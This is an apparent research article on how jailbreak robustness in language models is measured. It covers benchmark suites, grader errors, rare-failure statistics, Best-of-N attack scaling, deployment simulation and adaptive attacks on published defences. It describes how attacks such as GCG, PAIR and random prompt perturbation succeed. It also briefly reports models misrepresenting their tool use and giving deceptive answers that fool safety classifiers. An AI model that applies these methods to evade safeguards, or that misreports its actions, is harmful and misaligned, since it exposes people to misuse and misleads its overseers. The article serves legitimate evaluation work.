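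Long tests also take a lot of time and computation. At 30 minutes per request, one human attempt at all 240 requests in the Scale AI study could take 120 hours for each defence, before any reviews or second attempts. Kothamasu and colleagues needed about 15 hours to test an agent on their whole tasks and 36 hours on the split versions. They couldn't run the tasks in parallel because each one needed a clean copy of the simulated company. Running 100 many-shot prompts once, at 70,000 tokens each, uses 7 million tokens.

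Russinovich and colleagues recommend testing models with an automated attacker instead of a stored set of conversations. This solves the replay problem but makes scores harder to compare, because each model faces a different conversation and the result depends on how well the attacker is programmed. On the same 200 requests to the same Llama model, X-Teaming succeeded 65% of the time with its original code and 76% with Dou and Yang's version. Most of the newly successful attacks involved erasing failed messages from the conversation, so the model had no record of its earlier refusals.

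## What a fixed test suite contains and how it is graded

Most public test suites consist of single messages because these are easier to reuse than conversations. Researchers often fix only the harmful requests and generate new attack prompts for each model. A suite is strictly fixed only if the attack prompts also stay the same.

### Three public suites

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench in 2023 to test their suffix search. They wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly prompted an uncensored language model with five of them to generate ten more, until they had about 500. An attack succeeds if the tested model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction.

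Generating the requests with a model was quick but produced many repeats. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in the released version, so a model that has learned to refuse questions about bombs gets credit for it 24 times. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found only 58 distinct behaviours after merging different wordings of the same request.

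For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues summarised the usage policies of four AI developers and wrote 510 requests by hand. Of these, 200 resemble those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material, such as a profile of the person to be deceived, and 110 come with an image. The researchers tried to leave out requests that many people make for innocent reasons, and they wanted some for which a model would be more useful than a search engine. In a small check, one of them found answers on Google for half of 20 AdvBench requests but for none of 20 HarmBench requests with background material.

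The first HarmBench tests ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. The text attacks included GCG and similar suffix searches, PAIR, TAP, five of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques, and role-play scripts Shen and colleagues had collected. None used ciphers, translation or multi-turn conversations, and an answer generally had to be in English to count as a success.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful requests. Of these, 55 are original and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which tests for over-refusal. For example, one harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart is for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna.

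JailbreakBench also stores attack prompts, together with the responses and the grader's verdicts, so anyone can replay them.

### What suites are good for

Suites are most useful for comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, which made the results almost impossible to compare. Changing just the point at which testers cut off the model's response changed some success rates by up to 30%.

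Running the same attacks on many models showed that robustness varied a lot between model families, but size made no consistent difference within a family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This suggests that training matters more than size. An earlier study by Ganguli and colleagues found that larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but it tested only Anthropic's models.

Suites are also quick and cheap to run. Souly and colleagues can run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in their suite, StrongREJECT, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. By comparison, a new GCG search takes about 20 minutes for a single prompt, even on a small model. A developer can therefore rerun a suite after every change to a model to check whether an old weakness has returned.

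A failure on such a test shows that the model is vulnerable to an attack anyone can look up. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety, partly because a few hundred requests are too few to measure rare failures.

### How a suite goes out of date

A suite can contain only attacks that somebody has already devised. The table shows how often JailbreakBench's four initial attacks succeeded on its 100 requests.

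| Attack | Published | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a popular role-play script | March 2023 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | July 2023 | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR | October 2023 | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Hand-written template plus random search | April 2024 | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

On a test suite built from the first three attacks at the end of 2023, Llama 2 would have looked almost immune. A few months later, the fourth attack, a random search, succeeded on 90% of the requests to the same model. It needed less access than GCG because it used only the model's token probabilities, not its gradients.

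Developers also train their models on published attacks. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI probably patched the AIM jailbreak because it was so popular. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their adversarial suffixes before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. Souly and colleagues later found that two versions of GCG, the method that generates those suffixes, worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, perhaps because developers had trained the newer models against the suffixes.

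Once developers have fixed a known attack, the old prompts mainly test whether the fix worked, and it may not carry over to other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters against a constantly updated pool of GCG suffixes. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the similarly sized Llama 2, one of the models that had previously resisted GCG best. The training helped less against PAIR, TAP and other attacks unlike GCG. Seven of the 16 text attack methods in HarmBench are suffix searches, so an average across all of them probably overstates how well a model trained this way resists other kinds of attack.

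HarmBench reserves 410 of its requests for final testing and forbids researchers to tune attacks or defences on them. Outsiders can't check whether the developer of a closed model has followed this rule.

Attacks also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Although they studied a detector, a test suite made from the first month's jailbreaks would also have become less representative.

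The change was gradual enough that a detector could keep up by retraining weekly on its own labels, so most new jailbreaks in the data were probably variations on older ones. But Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks and optimised suffixes, and they simulated part of the data from votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. Their figures may understate how quickly attacks were changing in 2023 and don't measure the current rate of change.

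A suite may eventually become saturated, meaning that nearly every new model scores too well for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI describes its older standard tests for prohibited content as "relatively saturated" and now relies on harder tests, based on real conversations in which its existing models hadn't responded well. Models still have room to improve on these tests, but the failure rates don't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. OpenAI also keeps revising its policies, graders and data, which gives up some of the comparability that makes a fixed suite attractive. It warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable.

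Another way to keep the prompts current is to take them from recent traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. OpenAI forecast about the same overall rate of prohibited content as for GPT-5.5, including about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. This method is good for estimating behavior in ordinary use, but it is less informative about jailbreaks because users wrote those messages for the old model and the sample can't include attacks that people invent after the release.

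### Which safeguards the test includes

Even an up-to-date suite may test something other than the product. OpenAI's jailbreak score for GPT-5.6, for example, covers only the model, which is one layer of the product.

Outside researchers often can't turn off a developer's filters. Mazeika and colleagues couldn't when they tested Claude and Gemini models, so their results for those models combine the filters with the models' own refusals. Their results for OpenAI's models apparently don't include any filters, so anyone who ranks all these models by score is comparing different kinds of system.

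*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards such as refusal training. Tests with safeguards show how well those safeguards withstand attack, while tests without them show what the model could help an attacker do if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights.

FAR.AI illustrated the argument with models from 2024. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for them to answer. It then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the original questions correctly, so a test of knowledge alone would have shown little difference between them. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

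Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, but it got only 45% of the chemistry questions right. A report on compliance alone would make it look about as safe as o1, although an attacker who jailbroke o1 would probably get better answers.

When a product has several layers, testing the trained model separately from its classifiers also helps. Suppose two products each give harmful help on 1% of attempts. In product A, the model complies 2% of the time and a classifier blocks half of those responses. In product B, the model complies 50% of the time and the classifier blocks 98% of those responses. If an attacker finds a way past the classifiers, A's failure rate rises to 2% and B's to 50%. Testing only the finished products would miss this difference, and testing only the models would make B look far worse than it currently is.

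### How graders miscount

The simplest grading method, string matching, checks each response for phrases that usually appear in refusals, such as "I cannot", and counts every response without one as a successful jailbreak. This includes nonsense and evasive replies.

Souly and colleagues measured such errors by having five people rate 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully jailbroken. String matching scored responses 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order; on GPT-3.5, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one. A widely used grader based on GPT-4 scored responses 0.21 too high, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 too low.

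The StrongREJECT grader, which they designed to fix these problems, was only 0.01 too high on average. It uses a language model to decide whether the response is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and to rate how specific and convincing it is, each from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with no specific or convincing content. But a convincing answer may be wrong or answer a different question. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes a case in which PAIR turned a harmful request into a mostly harmless one and StrongREJECT still gave the response a high score.

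The effect of a grader's errors on a reported success rate depends on the true rate:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that the grader labels harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. Chao and colleagues measured both by comparing graders' labels with the majority label from three experts on 300 responses. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for their measurements.

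| Grader | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Reported if the true rate is 5% | Reported if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 64.2% | 9.1% | 66% | 78% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 30% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 14% | 50% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 11% | 24% |

When the true rate is 5%, there are 19 harmless responses for every harmful one, so false alarms outnumber missed harmful responses and every grader's measured rate is at least twice the true rate. When the true rate is 50%, GPT-4's false alarms and misses almost cancel out, while Llama Guard's measured rate is less than half the true rate. With Llama Guard as the grader, a model with a true rate of 50% therefore appears only a little more than twice as vulnerable as one with a true rate of 5%, instead of ten times.

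The 5% column is probably too pessimistic for a model that mostly gives plain refusals. A third of the 300 responses came from the over-refusal test XSTest, and those are unusually easy to misjudge. They produced many of the false alarms from HarmBench's classifier. But the same classifier agreed with people 93% of the time in its developers' own test and had almost no bias in the StrongREJECT study. A grader's published accuracy may therefore not hold for a different set of responses.

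Later studies have found similar problems. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a classifier trained for grading and three general chat models. The classifier caught 97.4% of harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. When the chat models flagged a response, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. For every 100 successful jailbreaks, the classifier would report about 117, and the chat model that caught the fewest would report only six or seven.

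The chat models also reversed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time when Gao added harmless framing to a response and left the harmful text unchanged. Gao recommends having people label a sample of the responses and using those labels to correct the reported rate.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a grader's resistance to manipulation depended heavily on both its instructions and the model behind it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that model graders can give more weight to politeness and formatting than to correctness or safety, and that some models produce harmful-sounding but deliberately false answers that fool safety classifiers.

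As with multi-turn attacks, an automated attack that stops when a grader marks a response as successful may have found only a grading mistake. JailbreakBench therefore forbids attack developers to use its official grader while searching. HarmBench provides a separate classifier for that purpose, but this only partly solves the problem because the two classifiers can make the same mistakes. On one set of test responses, the developers' classifier made 26 of the official classifier's 41 errors.

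Partial answers would be a problem even if every verdict were correct. Across all of Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's tests, models gave full help 22.6% of the time, while the leakage score, which gives partial credit, was 52.7%.

The industry consortium MLCommons has tried to standardise more of these choices. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a complete procedure, from experimental design to grading and reporting, because under earlier methods, choices unrelated to the attacks could affect results. A standard procedure makes scores easier to compare, but any bias in its grader will affect every score.

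### The jailbreak tax

A grader may correctly report that a model complied even though the answer is useless. Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate for requests to GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most answers were vague or incoherent, and the full version of one supposed set of bomb-making instructions contained nothing a reader could act on.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to measure on dangerous questions because checking the answers takes expertise and may itself be dangerous. They therefore trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke the models. Across eight jailbreaks and five sets of questions, the jailbroken models' answers were consistently less accurate than their normal ones. In mathematics,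 accuracy fell by up to 92%.

Souly and colleagues measured the same effect in two other ways. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to a model that no longer refused because its safety training had been removed, and to ordinary exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to worsen the answers most.

Whether a wrong answer should count as a successful jailbreak depends on the purpose of the test. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if, for example, the malicious code doesn't run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure safeguards separately from ability. StrongREJECT measures something closer to what an attacker cares about, but it scores answers higher if they look useful and doesn't check that they work.

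Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored poorly on StrongREJECT, often far below the success rates in the papers that introduced them. But when Souly and colleagues took the best result for each request, the average was at least 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. Picking the best of 37 scores favors responses the grader overrated, so this figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, the models were highly vulnerable to an attacker willing to try several methods.

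Jailbreaking lowers answer quality much less in some recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. If a new model complies as often as its predecessor but gives better answers when it does, the attack success rate on HarmBench will stay the same even though each successful jailbreak is more dangerous.

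## The arithmetic of rare failures and repeated attempts

A model that refuses all 1,000 prompts in a test suite could still have a true failure rate above zero, even if the grader makes no mistakes. If each prompt independently has a probability p of jailbreaking the model, the chance that none of n prompts succeeds is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the 95% upper bound on p, a result called the rule of three, because a higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests.

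If a test of 1,000 prompts produces no jailbreaks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the jailbreak rate is about 0.3%, so a million similar attempts could still include about 3,000 successes. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 prompts are too few to establish that. To get the bound down to one in a million, a developer would need to test about three million prompts without a jailbreak.

Even these bounds are too optimistic if the prompts repeat each other. AdvBench's 520 requests give a bound of 0.6%, but they cover only 58 distinct behaviours. If different wordings of the same request always succeed or fail together, the bound is 3/58, or about 5%. Grading errors also raise the bound: with a grader that misses 60.9% of harmful responses, as Llama Guard did in one comparison, the bound for 1,000 apparently clean prompts rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.8%.

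The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. OpenAI similarly cautioned in the GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Trying again

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

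1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, a 63% chance within 1,000 and a 95% chance within 3,000. If a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, p could still be as high as 0.003, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of success within 1,000 attempts.

Low success rates still matter for current models. Franco's fixed templates succeeded on 0.04% of attempts against Claude Fable 5. If each attempt independently had that chance, 1,000 attempts would have a 33% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts vary in their chance of success and aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher.

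### Why real attempts aren't independent

Requests differ in difficulty. If ten out of 100 requests succeed on 1% of attempts and the other 90 never succeed, the average success rate is 0.1%. Applying the formula to that average gives a prediction that 1,000 attempts at each request will produce harmful help for 63 of the 100 requests. The real number is ten, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts at any one of those ten is almost certain to succeed.

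*Depth, Not Breadth* reports a test of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, protected by either SAGE or a separate classifier. The researchers made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so the classifier let through about 20 times as many. Yet at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests with SAGE and on ten with the classifier. If all requests had been equally hard, the formula would have predicted about 18 and 99. The classifier's higher failure rate came from failing repeatedly on the same ten requests.

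Repeating an attempt also achieves nothing if the result is always the same. The same researchers found that one of their early experiments had sent an unchanging prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off, so the 100 attempts amounted to one. They reran everything with randomness on.

Attackers also learn which methods work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compares attackers who choose jailbreaks at random with attackers who use earlier results to choose the next one. When the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks and left only the ten weakest, the random attackers succeeded about 20% of the time on average across 15 models, while those who learned from results succeeded about 50% of the time. A tester who measures the average success rate of a collection of jailbreaks will therefore underestimate what an attacker who learns from earlier results can do with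 it.

Finally, attackers share what they find. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a jailbreak, on average one will succeed. If that person finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, all 1,000 may get harmful help.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on repeated attempts. The attack makes random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalisation, and sends new versions until one works or it has made N attempts. It doesn't use the replies to choose its next changes, so it is much simpler than PAIR or GCG.

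"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 HarmBench requests with up to 10,000 altered versions of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the unaltered wording, 41% within 100 altered versions and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000. With 100 versions per request, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded on half of the requests and cost $9 for the whole set. People checked every response that the automatic grader flagged, but they counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information.

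When Hughes and colleagues took altered text prompts that had worked and sent them again, the prompts succeeded only about 30% of the time. The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked for which requests. The attack seems to succeed by giving the model many slightly different chances to make a mistake. A test suite containing one altered version of each request would miss most of these failures.

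These models are now old, but the attack was still effective on GPT-4.1 mini, released in 2025. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded on 89% or 93% of requests within 1,000 attempts, depending on the grader.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate on most models approximately followed a power law:

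−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests on which the attack hasn't yet succeeded. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts roughly halve that share.

### Where the power law comes from

The power law is surprising because it falls much more slowly than the formula for repeated attempts predicts. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that individual requests in the Best-of-N data did follow exponential curves, even though the average over all requests followed a power law.

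This happens because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed on 10% of attempts, a quarter succeed on 1%, an eighth on 0.1%, and so on. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5.3%. The table compares this mixture with a set of requests that all have the average rate.

| Attempts at each request | Unbroken, mixed difficulty | Unbroken, equal difficulty |
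|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 58% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 16% | almost none |
| 10,000 | 8% | almost none |

In the mixed set, the first attempts break the easy requests, and later attempts break successively harder groups. After k attempts, most of the remaining requests have a per-attempt success probability below about 1/k. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks roughly one more group, which contains half of the remaining requests.

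Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general result. Let f(p) describe how common each success probability is among the requests, and suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is near zero. For large k, only requests with small p are likely to remain, and for these (1 − p)^k is approximately e^(−pk). The unbroken share is therefore

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

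The gamma function, Γ(b), is constant for a given b, so the unbroken share follows a power law in k. When b is smaller, more of the requests are very hard and the share falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that a power law can arise only if the success probabilities are spread in this way near zero.

This also explains an exception in the Best-of-N results, where the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack had broken every request to that model within its limit on attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in the average.

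Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the power law is exact, arguing that the exponent b rises slowly as the number of attempts grows. If so, a power law fitted to a small test will underestimate the success of a very long attack. Biroli fitted an alternative model to at most 100 altered versions of each request and used it to predict the results of 10,000. The evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the attacks added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. But Hughes and colleagues had also noticed success on GPT-4o rising slightly faster than their fitted curve.

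### Forecasting a long attack from a short one

A tester can use these curves to estimate the result of an attack that would be too expensive to run. Hughes and colleagues fitted power laws to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000. Their predictions for text attacks were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models.

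The formula for repeated attempts gives misleading predictions for hard requests when the success rate comes from a short test. If a request succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The tester would then record a rate of zero and predict that the request will never succeed, although 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success.

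Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating the whole spread of success probabilities across requests. They assume it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and find the curve that best fits the number of successes on each request. The fitted curve allows for requests that haven't succeeded yet but eventually would. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

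They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. ADV-LLM, an attack that generates suffixes, beat random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A tester who compared the attacks using single attempts would have misjudged which was more dangerous.

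Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also use a beta distribution, and they use more of their test attempts on the hardest requests. Requests that succeed 25% and 75% of the time will both usually succeed within a few attempts, so measuring the difference between them wastes attempts. Their method assumes that each request has a fixed chance of success. They point out that this excludes adaptive jailbreaks, where an attacker uses one reply to improve the next attempt.

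### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The methods above predict what happens when an attacker repeats the same requests. A developer also needs to know whether a few of the many different prompts sent after release will be unusually effective. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this by measuring how close each test prompt comes to succeeding.

A prompt that the model refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer if someone sends it again. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for every prompt in a test of, say, 1,000, and look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows. They assume, based on the mathematics of extreme events, that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts.

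For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

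The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used small sets of these prompts to forecast the results of large ones. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This is useful for distinguishing a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but if the forecast is 1%, the true probability could easily be 0.1% or 10%.

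Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of replies. But the model might give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for an important keyword. In 75% of cases, their method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

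The forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest values, so an unusual prompt can distort them. A small test may also contain no prompts of the most dangerous kind. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and simulated deployment prompts from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the model refuses. The researchers left the effect of such changes to later work.

### Replaying past conversations

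OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying past conversations through the new model, a method called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including prohibited content and deceiving the user about tools. Across the releases they studied, 13 prohibited-content rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. Replayed conversations also look less like tests. A detector classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in every traditional test.

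The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results and compared them with a baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. Its advantage was clearer among the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was more accurate in eight of these. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 turns, 21 times the predicted rate.

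Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as how the tools worked, and OpenAI can fix some of these. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a median error of only a factor of 1.2 from a test in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with what that model had really done. The result shows that the simulation is now a good copy of the real product, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the GPT-5.6 forecast. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making that forecast.

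Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. If the simulation finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three per million by the rule of three, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling.

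That would help with rare attacks already in the records, but it can't add attacks that nobody has tried. Past users had no reason to write prompts that exploit abilities the older model lacked. The simulation also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how an attacker would respond to the new model's refusal.

The records also leave out some existing attacks. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They excluded temporary chats and the API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Someone planning serious misuse has good reason to avoid that sample, and someone running thousands of automated attempts would probably use the API.

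### Estimating how many jailbreaks nobody has found

Testers can sometimes estimate how many jailbreaks they missed by comparing what two teams found. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one red team finds 20 jailbreaks and another finds 15, with five in common. The first team found a third of the second team's jailbreaks. If the second team's discoveries are a fair sample of all the jailbreaks that exist, the first team probably found about a third of those too. The estimated total is therefore

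20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Between them, the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different jailbreaks, so about 30 remain unfound. The estimate is very rough because the overlap is so small. With three jailbreaks in common instead of five, the estimated total would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38. The teams also have to agree on when two prompts count as the same jailbreak, which is difficult when an attacker can reword each one indefinitely.

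The calculation assumes that a jailbreak found by one team is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second team. Teams that search in similar ways break this assumption. Suppose 100 jailbreaks exist, but both teams try only role-play and persuasion, which account for 30 of them. If the teams independently find 20 and 15 of those 30, they will have about ten in common. The estimate is then 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, which leaves out the other 70 jailbreaks.

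Even teams that use different methods will tend to find the same easy jailbreaks, which also makes the estimate too low. Hughes and colleagues found that the requests that were hardest to jailbreak on one model were usually among the hardest on others, with rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical order. Two teams testing the same model will probably agree at least as closely about what is easy. Teams that deliberately divide the work make the estimate too high. If one tries only ciphers and the other only long conversations, they may find no jailbreaks in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

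A developer who wants a useful estimate should therefore choose teams with different backgrounds and let each search freely. The estimate will still miss attacks that neither team would think of. For example, dividing Anthropic's early crowdworkers into two teams would have revealed nothing about harmful code, because none of them tried to obtain it.

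## What happens when the tester adapts to the defence

An attacker can study a defence and build a jailbreak for it. Capture–recapture estimates and fixed test suites don't account for this, because they treat jailbreaks as things that already exist. Suppose the publisher of the detective novels adds a filter that blocks any reply containing the murderer's name. The prompts stored in a fixed suite no longer extract the name, so the filter gets a perfect score. But a tester who knows about the filter can ask for the murderer's occupation instead, which may identify the murderer without using the name.

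A fixed test measures how many known attacks still work. An adaptive test is a search for any attack that works within a budget. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, define the success rate for a budget of B messages per request as

ASR@B = (1/n) × Σ max(G(i, 1), G(i, 2), …, G(i, B))

Here the sum runs over all n harmful requests, and G(i, b) is 1 if message b gets harmful help with request i and 0 if it doesn't. One success is enough for a request to count, even after many failures.

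The same formula covers Best-of-N jailbreaking, which doesn't use the model's replies to choose the next message. An adaptive tester chooses each message using earlier replies, knowledge of the defence's design, or both.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

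Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are designed to stop prompt injection, so most of the study gives only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. All of them propose some attacks, score the results, keep the promising ones and try again.

- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they used only on RPO.
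- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It received the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked, then made five attempts per session, seeing the reply and a score each time. It ran 32 sessions for each request and learned from the results.
- The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write variations on earlier attempts, which another model rated from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times.
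- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defences rely on prompting. RPO adds a protective text that its designers optimised against known attacks. On HarmBench requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and GCG succeeded 96% of the time. The successful attacks were of the same types that worked without the defence. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks on these two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, depending on the model, while the search attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time.

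Another three defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers, where earlier single-turn attacks had averaged a 3.8% success rate. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search attacker reached 96%.

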